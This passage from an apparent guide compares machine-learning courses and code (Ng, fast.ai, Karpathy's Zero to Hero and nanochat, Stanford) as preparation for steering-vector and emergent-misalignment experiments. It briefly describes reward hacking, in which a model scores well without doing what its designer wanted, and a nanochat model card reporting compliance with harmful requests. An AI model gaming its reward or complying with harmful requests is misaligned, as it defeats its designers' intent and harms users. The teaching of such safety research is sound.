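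The transformer assignment has fewer hints than the earlier ones, so it is also a rough test of what guided exercises teach. The forum thread *Pedagogy of C5 W4 A1 Transformer* opens with a post by a former mathematics teacher with a doctorate in education, who admired the rest of the specialization. He had found the right answer to one exercise in TensorFlow's own tutorial, but wrote that the syntax "makes zero sense". The post has 99 likes. Several other learners had used the same tutorial, and one suspected that most people did. Another asked what the functions named "init" and "call" were for. In a TensorFlow model written as a Python class, "init" sets up the layers and "call" runs an input through them. PyTorch models usually have almost the same structure, with "forward" in place of "call". These learners had reached the last week of a five-course programme without learning to write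 a model this way.

Later in the same thread, a learner who passed in January 2023 described "kinda hacking my way through" with hints from the forum. The grader had accepted code the learner did not understand.

Missing hints are only one explanation. Many of the same people thought the week's lectures were too short and the instructions unclear, and frustrated learners are more likely to post. One person disagreed and found the difficulty realistic, since engineers often have to build a model from a high-level idea. Another had applied everything except the transformer material in his daily work, so guided exercises do carry over for some people. When Marc asked about later changes in *Have there been Improvements to Course 5*, mentors mentioned fewer errors and more ungraded labs but no substantial change since 2022.

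### TensorFlow or PyTorch

Most software for interpretability and post-training uses PyTorch, so a graduate of either specialization has to learn a second library. The ideas carry over, and an experienced programmer would adapt quickly, but a beginner would have more to learn. In *Update course 2 and 3 in MLS code examples using Pytorch instead of Tensorflow?*, a learner who valued Ng's explanations described mentally translating between TensorFlow and PyTorch while also taking a PyTorch course. A mentor advised her not to expect the code examples to be rewritten.

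DeepLearning.AI has added courses instead. Laurence Moroney's *PyTorch for Deep Learning Professional Certificate*, released in late 2025, takes another two months at ten hours a week. Learners build a transformer from its components and fine-tune language models, so it is more relevant to both tasks than either of Ng's programmes. It assumes they already know the basics of deep learning. DeepLearning.AI also offers a short course, *Attention in Transformers*, with code in PyTorch.

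### Do the short courses fill the gap?

DeepLearning.AI's short courses cover much of the post-training that the specializations omit. In *Post-training of LLMs* (2025), Banghua Zhu of the University of Washington explains SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with one lab on each. Learners teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, change what a chat assistant calls itself, and reward correct answers in mathematics. The nine lessons take 76 minutes in total, which leaves little time to examine the training code. Still, the lab on the assistant's identity is a narrow fine-tuning experiment. A learner could turn it into a small version of Task B by asking the model unrelated questions before and after training, and by training a second copy on neutral pairs as a control.

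The reinforcement learning lab uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which is also the subject of *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning LLMs With GRPO*, an 83-minute course with Predibase, a company that sells fine-tuning services. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's reward r becomes an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

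If two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training pushes the model towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The course also covers judge models and penalties against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

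*Fine-tuning & RL for LLMs* (2025), which Sharon Zhou teaches in partnership with the chip maker AMD, covers much more. Its five modules cover the loss and its gradients, LoRA, RLHF, evaluation, synthetic data and deployment. The third module is the closest DeepLearning.AI comes to teaching the methods of a safety experiment, with lessons on test sets, reward hacking, error diagnosis and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail). The videos take about four and a half hours, and the labs and quizzes in the first four modules add another seven, although DeepLearning.AI lists the course at 6 hours 10 minutes. The videos are open to everyone, but the graded labs require Pro.

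The course is for people who ship products. Its stated audience includes software engineers and product managers, and the last module covers production pipelines and rules for deciding whether to release a model. Safety researchers ask different questions about the same model, such as whether fine-tuning caused unintended changes. Automatic marking has limits here too. In March 2026, one learner reported getting full marks on the third module's lab with a fine-tuned model that had answered none of 300 questions correctly.

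A post on the technology forum Hacker News, *A Candid Review of DeepLearning.ai's Short Courses*, argues that most of the short courses are showcases for commercial products. For example, it describes the course on evaluating and debugging generative models as a guide to the experiment-tracking service Weights & Biases. The warning is fair for the catalogue as a whole, but it applies less to the post-training courses, which teach more than how to call an interface and cover methods that work with any open-weight model. These courses are too brief to teach transformer internals, and they leave the learner to work out controls, random seeds and statistics.

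### Who should take this route

The specializations suit a person who has never studied machine learning and is unlikely to finish an unstructured course. Ng introduces ideas in a sensible order, which avoids the problem Skycak described of learning mathematics backwards from one gap to the next. One learner in the transformer thread had almost no programming background before the Deep Learning Specialization and could write simple deep learning programs by the end. About 92% of reviewers gave the beginners' programme five stars and 87% gave the deep learning one the same rating, although people who gave up early may be less likely to leave a review.

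The certificate is a weaker reason to enrol. It may help with an employer who recognizes it, and the Deep Learning Specialization is recommended for college credit, which participating US institutions can accept or refuse. But the certificate is weak evidence of research ability, because completed notebooks are public and an AI assistant can fill in the missing lines. A small experiment with readable code would give a safety programme better evidence.

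The main argument against completing both specializations is time. They take about 221 hours in total, with perhaps ten spent on the transformer module. A learner who does everything in order spends weeks on decision trees, recommender systems and image recognition before reaching attention, and finishes without having read a language model's activations or compared a fine-tuned model with a control. Some of the older material is still useful, but someone who already programs well can learn it faster elsewhere.

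Taking only the first three courses of the Deep Learning Specialization keeps most of the benefit. They take about 54 hours and cover gradients, training and the basics of project design. A learner would then understand most of what happens during the fine-tuning in Task B, but would need to learn PyTorch and study the transformer properly before attempting either task alone.

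## What does fast.ai teach, and does it suit safety research?

Jeremy Howard, a former president of the data science competition site Kaggle, founded fast.ai in 2016 with Rachel Thomas. They wanted to open up the field. Thomas (2026) recalls in *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup* that a small, homogeneous elite controlled it at the time. Their free course, Practical Deep Learning for Coders, uses PyTorch, so its graduates, unlike Ng's, don't have to switch libraries. Learners need about a year of programming experience, and high-school mathematics is enough to start. Free notebook services provide the computing power.

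### Part 1

The current edition of part 1 dates from July 2022. *Practical Deep Learning* lists nine lessons of about 90 minutes each, although the launch post, *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2022* (Howard, 2022), describes only eight. Those eight total about twelve hours of video.

In the first five minutes of lesson 1, learners watch the full training run of a model that would have been at the research frontier in 2015. In lesson 2, they train an image classifier on data they have collected and put it on the web. Lesson 3 explains gradient descent and matrix products, and learners fit a curve by hand, dragging sliders and watching the loss change. Lesson 4 covers natural language processing. In lesson 5, they write a neural network and its training loop in Python, starting from a single-layer regression and adding layers.

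Lesson 6 covers random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Lesson 7 covers recommender systems, which predict the missing entries in a table of users and products. It also introduces embeddings, the learned vectors that represent each user or product. This part also applies to language models, which look up a vector for each token in the same way. Lesson 8 explains the inner workings of the convolutional networks that learners have been using on images since the start.

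Five of the eight lessons are mainly about images, tables or recommendations, and only one is about language. Much of the practical work uses fastai, Howard's library built on top of PyTorch. Researchers who study language models rarely use fastai.

### One lesson, from working model to mechanism

Howard teaches top-down. Learners begin with a complete, working network, then study how its tools work, and later how the tools behind those tools work. In *Lesson 4*, for example, the model has to predict how similar two short phrases are. The data come from a Kaggle competition on US patents and contain 36,473 pairs of phrases, each with a patent category and a similarity score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. "Wood article" and "wooden article" score 1, while "abatement" and "forest region" score 0.

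Howard joins each pair and its category into one string, with a label before each part so that the model can tell them apart. He then picks a small pretrained transformer, DeBERTa v3. He has to use that model's tokenizer, because another model's vocabulary would give the tokens the wrong numbers. In his test sentences, the tokenizer keeps "platypus" as one token but splits "g'day" into three. Howard sets aside a quarter of the rows for validation and trains on the rest, using a ready-made training loop from Hugging Face's Transformers library. Within minutes, on Kaggle's free hardware, the predictions reach a correlation of 0.834 with the true scores.

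He returns to the sliders to explain why this works so quickly. Suppose we know that in a half-finished model, slider A is right, B is nearly right and C could be anything. Fine-tuning sets C and adjusts B slightly. In a network, C corresponds to the last matrix, which turns the final activations into an answer. The library replaces this matrix with a random one, so training has to fit it almost from scratch, while the earlier layers need only small changes.

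Some of the predictions then turn out to be below 0 or above 1. Because the model has a single output, the library has treated the task as a regression, and nothing keeps the output in range. Howard simply clips the stray values for now. Lesson 5 introduces the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Learners thus meet the sigmoid as the cure for a fault they have already seen.

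Howard also teaches correlation by its behaviour. He refuses to show the formula, which in his view "tells you nothing", and shows scatter plots of Californian housing data. In one of them, removing the districts with 15 or more rooms per house, about seven points, raises the correlation from 0.43 to 0.68. Anyone who has seen that plot will remember what outliers can do. But leaving out the formula has a cost:

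r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Howard tells the class that clipping the predictions will "definitely improve" the correlation. Clipping never moves a prediction further from the true score, but it can lower the correlation, which doesn't measure that distance. Suppose the true scores are 0, 0.5 and 1 and the predictions are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Every prediction is too low by 0.5, but the correlation formula subtracts the means, so the correlation (r) is exactly 1. Clipping changes the predictions to 0, 0 and 0.5, and r falls to 0.87.

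The lesson also leaves the attention mechanism for part 2, so learners use the transformer as a black box. Howard even says that transformers are not structured to predict the next word, and describes how they learn to fill in deleted words instead. Many text classification models learn this way, but GPT-2 is a transformer that predicts the next token. Later in the lesson, he shows text that GPT-2 and GPT-3 generated. A learner who took the remark literally would begin Task A with the wrong idea of the model.

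The discussion of validation is probably the most useful part of the lesson for safety experiments. In a Kaggle competition on identifying fish in photographs, many entrants' models recognized the boats instead, because certain boats tended to catch certain fish. Their accuracy looked excellent until the test set included new boats. Howard also warns that someone who tries two models a day for three months will have tried 180, and some of them will score well by luck. If all 180 were equally good and each measured accuracy had an independent standard error of one percentage point, the highest-scoring model would look about 2.7 points more accurate than it was. The 20% rate of emergent misalignment has a similar weakness, because it comes from eight selected questions.

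### Top-down or bottom-up?

Howard argues that learners should have a context and a purpose they understand intuitively before they manipulate algebraic symbols. The book behind the course borrows an analogy from the education scholar David Perkins, in which children learn baseball by playing the whole game long before they study the physics. Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google, wrote in his endorsement of the book that most people learn best by seeing examples first.

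In *Bottom-Up Versus Top-Down Arguments in Machine Learning Education*, Skycak agrees that the goal should decide which subjects to study, but thinks each subject should be learned from the basics up. He argues that projects are good for combining and extending what people already know, but that beginners who first meet an idea inside a project are easily overwhelmed and would learn it faster in a simpler setting with more support. He also thinks the dispute never ends because some people take knowing machine learning to mean completing a standard project with a library, while others take it to mean proving theorems.

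Both sides offer little evidence. Skycak invokes the science of learning without naming a study, and draws on his experience teaching high-school students, one of whom won a $250,000 science prize for a model that found 1.5 million unknown objects in space. Howard cites the same alumni successes he used to support his claim about mathematics. Neither reports comparing similar learners taught in the two orders.

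Individual accounts show where learners can struggle with the top-down method. A software engineer who had dropped out of high school told Skycak that fast.ai had made the need for mathematics obvious. The engineer then went back to algebra and worked up through calculus, linear algebra and statistics. Rajan (2024), in *FastAI Lesson 4*, describes copying Howard's language code exactly, running into changes in the Transformers library and having no idea what the code was doing. Rajan understood it only after debugging it, which suggests that fixing the code was more instructive than copying it.

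For safety research, the order of the material probably matters less than how far a learner gets into the underlying code. Someone who stops after lesson 4 can call a training function but won't have written one, which learners do in lesson 5.

### Part 2

Part 2 goes much deeper. In more than 30 hours of video, learners rebuild Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. *From Deep Learning Foundations to Stable Diffusion* (Howard, 2023) asks for learners who have finished part 1 or can already write a training loop from scratch and compete on Kaggle. A student's notes, *Practical Deep Learning For Coders 2022, Lesson 9* (2022), say this part is labelled "(Im)practical" because many of its details are unnecessary for using a model but essential for research.

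In fast.ai's *9: Stable Diffusion*, learners also start with a working system, using a ready-made library to generate images before they study its components. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The image starts as random noise, and at each step another network predicts the noise in it and a scheduler determines how much to remove. An autoencoder lets these steps run on a compressed version of the image.

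Learners also adjust the guidance scale, g, which controls how strongly the prompt affects the image. The calculation is short:

predicted noise = u + g(c − u)

Here u is the network's prediction without the prompt and c is its prediction with it. At g = 1 the result is c, and a larger g pushes the image further towards the prompt. In Task A the learner also scales the difference between two vectors and adds it, but at a middle layer instead of the output.

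From then on the course is largely bottom-up. Learners implement what they need in plain Python before they may use the PyTorch version, and build a small framework called miniai. They experiment with learning rates, batch sizes and initialization, and practise reading and implementing research papers. They also write hooks, small functions that record a layer's activations as data passes through it. Recording activations with hooks is the main programming technique in Task A.

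The drawback is the course's choice of models. Wailes's *Fast.ai* lists seventeen lessons. Attention and transformers come sixteenth, and five of the last seven lessons are about generating or sharpening images.

### What a learner can do afterwards

| Skill | After part 1 | After part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor programming | Basic calculations in PyTorch | Strong |
| Training loops | Can write a simple one | Can build a framework around one |
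| Transformer internals | Almost nothing | One late lesson |
| Tokenization and sampling | Tokenization, but no text generation | Little more on text |
| Post-training | Can fine-tune a model that scores text | Can adapt an image model to new subjects |
| Model libraries | First use of Hugging Face Transformers | Diffusers, Accelerate |
| Experimental design and statistics | Validation sets, metrics, outliers | Practice in comparing training settings |

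After part 1, a learner understands the fine-tuning run in Task B, but still has to switch to a model that generates text, attach LoRA, sample answers, and design the control and a way to judge the answers. Task A still requires separate study of the transformer. Someone who finishes part 2 could confidently record and change activations, and would mainly need to learn how GPT-2 is built. The two parts contain more than 40 hours of video, not counting exercises.

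Advice within AI safety has differed on whether fast.ai's course is worth the time. In 2022, an introductory alignment course listed Practical Deep Learning as the default option for participants who needed machine learning. The same list suggested reproducing deep reinforcement learning papers and applying for internships in mainstream machine learning, and a broad practical course suits those plans. Nanda and Smith, writing with interpretability in mind, judged fast.ai good but more effort than necessary. They point out that people in ordinary machine learning can often treat the model as a black box, but an interpretability researcher has to know how all of its parts work. Their shorter route is Karpathy's video and an exercise in which the learner writes GPT-2 from a template with tests. This is better advice for a future interpretability researcher, because the twelve hours of part 1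 don't cover the internals of the transformer.

### fast.ai since 2024

fast.ai has not revised the deep learning course since 2022. In July 2026 its page still presented the 2022 edition and announced part 2 as new. When a learner asked about updates in the forum thread *The future of the fast.ai course*, one reply conceded that the tools might soon show their age but knew of no better place for "the timeless basics". That seems fair for gradient descent and validation. The language lesson has aged more, as Rajan's trouble with the changed library shows.

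The founders have turned to other work. In November 2024 fast.ai joined Answer.AI, a research and development company that Howard also leads. In *A New Chapter for fast.ai*, Howard (2024) argues that making AI accessible used to mean teaching people to train models. He thinks language models changed this, much as the iPhone let people use the internet without understanding its protocols. The argument is sound for people who want to use AI but weaker for safety researchers, who need to know how training changes a model because that is often what they study.

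The same post announced a new course, How to Solve It With Code, whose first 1,000 places sold out within a day. In October 2025 Howard emailed all fast.ai forum users about a new version, mainly for experienced programmers, AI practitioners and data scientists. The course teaches learners to work with AI assistants by writing a few lines of code at a time, checking the output of each piece and asking the AI for help with single steps. Whitaker (2025), in *Launching Solveit, the antidote to AI fatigue*, traces this method to the mathematician George Pólya, who divided problem-solving into understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and looking back.

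*Course Details* lists ten lessons on coding puzzles, web programming, writing, system administration and startups. They use PyTorch only to speed up algorithms, so the course does not replace Practical Deep Learning or help a learner gain the transformer knowledge in Task A. By December 2026, its platform, Solveit, charged by use and included courses at no extra cost.

The working habit is still useful, and people can adopt it without the platform. For example, someone who has an AI assistant write the code for Task B can print one tokenized example, check which tokens count towards the loss, train for a few steps and read some of the model's answers before starting the full run.

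## What does Karpathy's Zero to Hero teach, and where does it stop?

Neural Networks: Zero to Hero reverses fast.ai's order by starting with single numbers and their derivatives. By the seventh of eight videos, learners have built a small GPT, the kind of transformer that Task A uses. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, offers the series free on YouTube. On the course page, he asks for solid Python and introductory mathematics, such as derivatives and the normal distribution. He teaches with language models because he expects most of what people learn from them to carry over to fields such as computer vision.

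### The eight lectures

The videos last 14 hours 32 minutes in total.

| Lecture | Length | What the learner builds | Skills it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. micrograd | 2h25m | An autograd engine for single numbers, and a small network that uses it | Training loops |
| 2. Bigram model | 1h57m | A model that predicts each letter of a name from the letter before | Tensor programming, sampling |
| 3. Multilayer perceptron | 1h15m | A network that reads several earlier letters | Training loops, some experimental design |
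| 4. Activations and gradients | 1h55m | Plots that show whether a network is training well | Training loops |
| 5. Manual backpropagation | 1h55m | The gradients of the same network, without autograd | Tensor programming |
| 6. WaveNet | 56m | A deeper network that merges letters in stages | Tensor programming |
| 7. GPT | 1h56m | A small transformer | Transformer internals, sampling |
| 8. Tokenizer | 2h13m | The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT series | Tokenization |

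The engine in the first lecture records every addition and multiplication, then works backwards through the record with the chain rule. For example, if L = ab + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, then a affects L through both the product and the last term. The slope through the product is b, or 3, and the slope through the last term is 1, so the gradient of L with respect to a is 4. An engine that overwrote the first contribution instead of adding the second would get this wrong. Gradients add in the same way throughout a transformer, because each layer reads the residual stream and also passes it on unchanged, so the gradient at any point in the stream is a sum over both routes.

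The bigram model is little more than a table with a row and a column for each letter, but it has everything else a language model needs: a loss, a way to reduce it and a way to sample. In the next lectures, the learner mostly replaces the part that makes the prediction. The third lecture introduces separate training, development and test sets, which is most of what the series teaches about experimental design. The sixth lecture, which follows a 2016 DeepMind design, matters least for work on language models, though it gives practice in keeping track of array shapes.

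In the last lecture, learners implement byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring symbols. In the words "low", "lower" and "lowest", "l" and "o" occur together three times, so they can merge first, and "lo" then merges with "w". These two merges reduce the 14 letters to 8 tokens. Karpathy traces many odd behaviours of language models to the way text is split into tokens. For instance, GPT-2's vocabulary has different tokens for "happy" with and without a space before it, which matters to anyone comparing prompts in Task A.

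In 2024 Karpathy also made a four-hour video, not listed on the course page, that reproduces the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. He first writes the model in PyTorch and loads OpenAI's published parameters into it, then trains a new copy from scratch. Of his material, this video is the closest to Task A, because the learner ends up with readable code for the same model the exercise uses.

### A whole GPT in 200 lines

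In February 2026, Karpathy published *microgpt*, a Python script of about 200 lines that trains a GPT without any libraries. The training data are some 32,000 first names. The 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name make 27 tokens, and each token becomes a vector of 16 numbers. The model has one layer, reads at most 16 tokens, and is small enough that a reader can count its parameters by hand.

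| Part | Matrices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| Position embedding | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| Attention | Four of 16 × 16 | 1,024 |
| Feed-forward network | 64 × 16 and 16 × 64 | 2,048 |
| Output | 27 × 16 | 432 |

The total is 4,192 parameters. The four attention matrices produce the queries, keys and values and combine the results, and the feed-forward network widens each vector to 64 numbers and then shrinks it again. If the vectors have width d, each layer has 4d² parameters for attention and 8d² for the feed-forward network. A model of this design with N layers and a vocabulary of V tokens therefore has 12Nd² + 2Vd parameters, plus any for positions.

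An untrained model that spread its probability evenly would give each token 1/27, for a loss of ln 27, or about 3.30. The script prints 3.37 at the first step, because the random starting parameters make the predictions slightly uneven and each step uses a single name. After 1,000 steps the loss is around 2.37. Since exp(2.37) is about 10.7, the model's uncertainty is then about the same as if eleven tokens were equally likely, instead of 27. The script never reaches the end of the list, so apart from any duplicates, it computes each loss on a name it has not yet trained on. No model could reach zero, the lowest possible loss Karpathy gives, on new names, because nobody can be certain what letter a name will start with.

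The script then generates names such as "kamon" and "vialan" at a temperature of 0.5, dividing the scores by 0.5 before applying softmax. In the three-token example from the mathematics section, this would change probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The generated names are therefore more conventional than names sampled from the distribution the model learned. In Task B, the same setting could make a rare misaligned answer less likely to appear in the samples.

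Karpathy also provides six versions of the program, from a table of letter pairs to the finished script, so learners can see what each addition changes. Unlike Ng's transformer notebook, the finished script places normalization where GPT-2 does. Learners can also see the residual stream in it as a single line of code.

### Activation statistics and gradients by hand

The fourth and fifth lectures are useful preparation for interpretability, though neither adds a better model. Their network uses the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 − tanh²(x). If a neuron's output is 0.99, the slope is about 0.02, so only about 2% of the gradient gets through. A neuron with outputs this extreme on every input hardly learns. Learners plot each layer's activations and gradients to find such neurons, then correct the scale of the starting parameters. They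 also add batch normalization, which current language models rarely use.

The loss can reveal faults before training begins. With 27 tokens, a starting loss of 10 would mean that the untrained network was assigning high probability to the wrong tokens, so something must be wrong with its initial scale.

An interpretability researcher needs the same habit of looking at activations before interpreting them. In Task A, plotting the length of the residual vector at each position would reveal the abnormal first token and help with choosing α. If typical vectors had length 60 and the steering vector had length 3, α = 1 would add a vector 5% as long as the original, and α = 20 would add one just as long. The sensible range for α depends on these lengths, so it differs between layers and models.

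In the fifth lecture, learners work backwards through the loss, both linear layers, tanh, batch normalization and the embedding table. The first step gives p − y, the gradient derived earlier for three tokens. The method also answers a question that Task A raised. No simple formula gives the exact effect of a steering vector in a middle layer, but the gradient gives an estimate. If m is some output, such as the gap between the scores of two words, and h is the activation vector, then

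change in m ≈ α(∇ₕm · v)

One backward pass gives ∇ₕm for every layer and position, so a researcher can compare thousands of possible interventions without running each one. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate, which holds only for small α. For example, the slope of tanh at 0 is 1, so increasing the input from 0 to 2 would give a rise of 2 in the output under this assumption, but the actual rise is 0.96. Someone who has derived these gradients by hand is more likely to remember this limit. But Task A involves no gradients, so a learner in a hurry could leave the fifth and sixth lectures until later.

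### Where the lectures stop

By the end, a learner has a small model that continues text. The eight lectures have no exercises in supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning, and learners never load an open-weight model, alter its activations or attach LoRA adapters. They judge their models by the loss and by reading samples. The series doesn't cover controls, judge models or how a model behaves when someone asks it for bad advice.

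Most people then need only a few more days of work to do Task A. They need to load GPT-2 with a library and learn to read and change its activations. For Task B, they already understand the training loop and sampling, but the fine-tuning tools, the control and the measurement are all new to them.

Karpathy's *microgpt* guide covers post-training only briefly and without code. His personal page separates Zero to Hero, the technical track, from his videos for a general audience. One of those videos, Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT, explains post-training but doesn't have viewers implement it. People who want to implement the post-training stages themselves can take Stanford's CS336, a much harder course, or use Karpathy's own code.

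### nanochat: the rest of the pipeline

Karpathy released that code, nanochat, in October 2025. Willison (2025) counted around 8,000 lines, mostly Python with PyTorch, which train a chatbot and let the user talk to it in a browser. Nanochat comes with guides but no lectures, so it suits people who have finished Zero to Hero better than it suits beginners.

*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes five stages in the original version. The code trains a tokenizer, then pretrains the model on educational web pages. In "mid-training", the model learns from dialogues, multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning follows, then an optional stage of reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Without that last stage, the process took 3 hours 51 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors, according to the *nanochat* README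 (Karpathy, 2025). At $24 an hour for the machine, that costs about $92.

Others have since published scores for larger versions. *nanochat-d34-rl*, by pankajmathur, continued from a 34-layer model that Karpathy pretrained. *nanochat d24* used one consumer graphics card. *pretraining-priors-d26-rl*, by Julian Minder of Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers, describes a 26-layer model from August 2026. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved.

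| Model | After mid-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers (October 2025) | 2.5% | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| 34 layers | 11.4% | 13.3% | 23.1% |
| 24 layers, one graphics card | – | 10.2% | 16.5% |
| 26 layers (August 2026) | – | 1.7% | 16.8% |

On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, Karpathy's model went from 33 correct answers to 60 and then to 100. The last gain is 3.0 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.9, so luck in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it. The developers also used different data and settings across the rows, so the rows don't isolate the effect of size.

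The reinforcement learning script, *chat_rl.py*, is short enough to study line by line. The model writes 16 answers to each question. Karpathy puts "GRPO" in quotation marks in a note at the top because he has removed most of what distinguishes the method. His version has no KL penalty, and an answer's advantage is just its reward minus the group's mean. In the earlier example of two right answers out of eight, the advantages would be 0.75 and −0.25 instead of 1.73 and −0.58.

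This arithmetic also shows why weak models learn slowly. If a model had a 4.6% chance of answering each question correctly, all 16 of its answers to a question would be wrong 47% of the time (0.954¹⁶), and it would learn nothing from those questions. The share is larger in practice because real questions vary in difficulty.

Higher scores do not necessarily mean the model can calculate. After reinforcement learning, Minder's model still answered that 23 plus 58 equals 58. Silberstein's guide to nanochat includes a training example in which the model passes each sum to a small Python calculator and copies the result. Dependence on that tool might explain the failure, though Minder concludes only that the model improved on word problems in the training format. The models may also have become worse at other tasks. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Minder's model dropped from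 10 correct to 5 and pankajmathur's from 17 to 11. Chance could explain either drop. A learner could check by repeating the run with several seeds, which would be good practice for Task B.

A nanochat model is a poor subject for Task B. According to the card for the fine-tuned version of Minder's model, *pretraining priors d26 sft* (2026), it has had no safety training, complies with harmful requests and "hallucinates freely". It already behaves so badly that a learner would struggle to detect any further bad behaviour. The nanochat code is much better suited to questions about pretraining. Minder inserted correlations into the pretraining text and compared the resulting model with an untreated one, which nobody can do with a downloaded model whose pretraining is over. The treated model scored 13.7% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning, against 16.8% for the control. Minder ran reinforcement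 learning only once for each model, so the gap might come from the random seed.

Such experiments have become cheaper. Training the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could spend 3.04 hours and about $73 to train a model that outscored it on a set of 22 tests (Willison, 2026). The *nanochat* README of spring 2026 gives about two hours and $48, and RepoPilot, an automatic summary of the code, lists a time of 1.65 hours from 14 March. A 12-layer model takes about five minutes, or $2, to train on the same machine, so a student can afford to repeat an experiment with several random seeds. *nanochat* also runs on a single processor, but takes eight times as long. A university course text, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), has students train a model with only four layers.

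The search for speed has made the code less typical of other language models. Wang (2026), in *Nanochat*, explains that every other layer now has its own table of token vectors, which the model adds to the attention values. These tables hold about 55% of the parameters. Information about a token can thus enter a late layer without passing through the residual stream, and an interpretability researcher who looked only at the stream would miss it. Minder's model seems to do without the tables. It has 26 layers, a width of 1,664 and a vocabulary of 32,768, and the formula from *microgpt* gives

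12 × 26 × 1,664² + 2 × 32,768 × 1,664 ≈ 972.9 million

which is the total on the model's card. For Task A, GPT-2 remains the simpler choice.

### How long it takes, and whether typing along is enough

Zero to Hero takes much longer to work through than its running time suggests. Song (2026), in *I Spent a Week Studying Karpathy's Zero to Hero*, estimates that each two-hour video takes closer to ten hours for someone who reproduces the exercises. The first four took Song a full week, even though many of the ideas were already familiar. At that rate the series takes about 80 hours, compared with 127 for Ng's Deep Learning Specialization. This is one person's estimate, and an experienced PyTorch programmer would need less time.

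In suioir's Hacker News thread *Neural Networks* (January 2026), commenters' opinions of Karpathy's videos depended largely on what they already knew. One commenter had tried books, Coursera, a university class and fast.ai, and thought the videos were by far the best for building intuition. Another found them slow for people from neighbouring fields, and a third could not follow even the first video. A fourth questioned opening with autograd, which most PyTorch users never need to understand, and recommended Ng for complete beginners. That commenter also thought "From Zero to LLMs" would be a more accurate title. The narrow focus is an advantage for safety research, because students don't have to spend weeks on decision trees or image recognition.

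A harder problem is that viewers can get Karpathy's code to work by copying it. Wagner, in *I'm in Vibe Coding Hell*, describes students who code along with six-hour videos, feel they understand, and freeze when they have to write something on their own. Wagner co-founded Boot.dev, which sells programming courses, and is writing about tutorials in general. Invent with Python (2026) makes a similar complaint and recommends taking notes and writing a tutorial for others, which exposes gaps the writer had not noticed. Neither source offers data, but some people had the same trouble with the transformer assignment in Ng's specialization once the hints ran out.

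Learners can test themselves by closing the video and rewriting the GPT in an empty file. The loss before training should be close to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Changing the last token of a prompt should leave the predictions at all earlier positions the same; if they change, the attention mask is letting earlier positions use later tokens. The numerical gradient check from Ng's course works here too. A learner who can find out why one of these tests failed understands much more than one who can only reproduce the code.

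AI assistants make it easier to skip this work. Karpathy wrote in *HackerTube* in October 2026 that he no longer reads or writes code and has Claude do everything. But he has also said that "you cannot outsource your understanding" (quoted by Eidhof in *Learning in the age of LLMs*). The two positions are compatible for someone who already knows what the code should do, but a newcomer who has never written a training loop is less able to notice that an assistant has built the wrong one.

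### The course that has not arrived

Karpathy planned a successor to Zero to Hero. In July 2024, he founded Eureka Labs to produce courses in which a teacher writes the material and an AI assistant guides the students (Willison, 2024). Its first product was to be LLM101n, an undergraduate course in which students train their own AI system. In October 2025, Karpathy still planned to make nanochat the course's final project, but the spring 2026 version of nanochat's README no longer mentions the course.

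Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026. In *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of 'vibe coding,' defects*, Roytburg (2026) connects the job with a March experiment in which an AI agent tested 700 changes to the training code of a small language model. The 20 improvements it found cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Karpathy wrote that he planned to resume his education work "in time", and VentureBeat inferred that at least his own work for the school would pause. The Zero to Hero page still ends with the word "ongoing", but newcomers are better off planning around the existing videos and code than waiting for LLM101n.

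## What do Stanford's vision and language courses, CS231n and CS224N, offer?

Karpathy helped start CS231n, Stanford's course on deep learning for computer vision, in 2015. Stanford also teaches CS224N, on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Both courses last ten weeks and end with a research project, and much of their material is free to the public. CS224N is the better preparation for most safety research because it covers topics from word vectors to the training of reasoning models.

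### CS231n since 2015

*Lecture 1* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) divides CS231n into an introduction and four groups of lectures. Stanford's *Schedule* for 2025 lists the topics in more detail.

| Lectures | Group | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | Deep learning basics | Linear classifiers, softmax, optimizers, backpropagation |
| 5–12 | Perceiving and understanding | Convolutional and recurrent networks, transformers, object detection, video, distributed training, self-supervised learning |
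| 13–17 | Generating and interacting | Image generation, 3D vision, vision and language, robots |
| 18 | Human-centred AI | Applications and social effects |

The 2026 edition follows nearly the same order, though a lecture on world models, which predict how a scene will change, seems to have replaced the one on robot learning. Students need Python, college calculus and linear algebra, and basic probability.

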